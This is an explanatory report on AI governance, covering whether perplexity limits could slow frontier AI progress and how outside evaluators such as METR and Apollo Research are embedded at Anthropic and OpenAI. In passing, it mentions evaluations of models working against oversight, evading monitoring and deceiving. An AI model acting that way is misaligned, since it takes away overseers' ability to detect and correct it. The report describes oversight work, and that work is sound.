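
Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. The figures below, for OpenAI's models, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

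| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the score by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends in loss across companies, but not the levels.

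*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's scores on this measure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have stopped very few of the company's releases. The post still supports publishing the scores as one measure among several.

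Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a capability two years away would take just under four years to arrive under a limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of improvement.

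A perplexity limit would therefore probably protect less each year, as a compute threshold does. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the danger more directly but are harder to measure, as the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold shows. Perplexity may work best as a trigger for closer testing, which is roughly how the EU uses compute.

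### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have let in outside evaluators without waiting for a law. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. Its later post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff and less access for the other evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations.

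| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and the pace of AI research | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against oversight, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
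| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

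*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. The promise shrank in about two months, before the evaluators had found anything that could embarrass the company. If OpenAI extends their access after the pilots, as it says it expects to, the shortfall will look more like a cautious start.

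Apollo did negotiate one useful protection, the right to describe the limits of its own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction limits its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. Readers can then at least tell where evidence is missing, which they often cannot do with a company's own report.

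Under the terms announced at the two companies, an evaluator cannot stop a training run or block a change to a framework. The evaluation scopes announced at OpenAI also do not cover whether the company followed its own halt rule for Astra in August.
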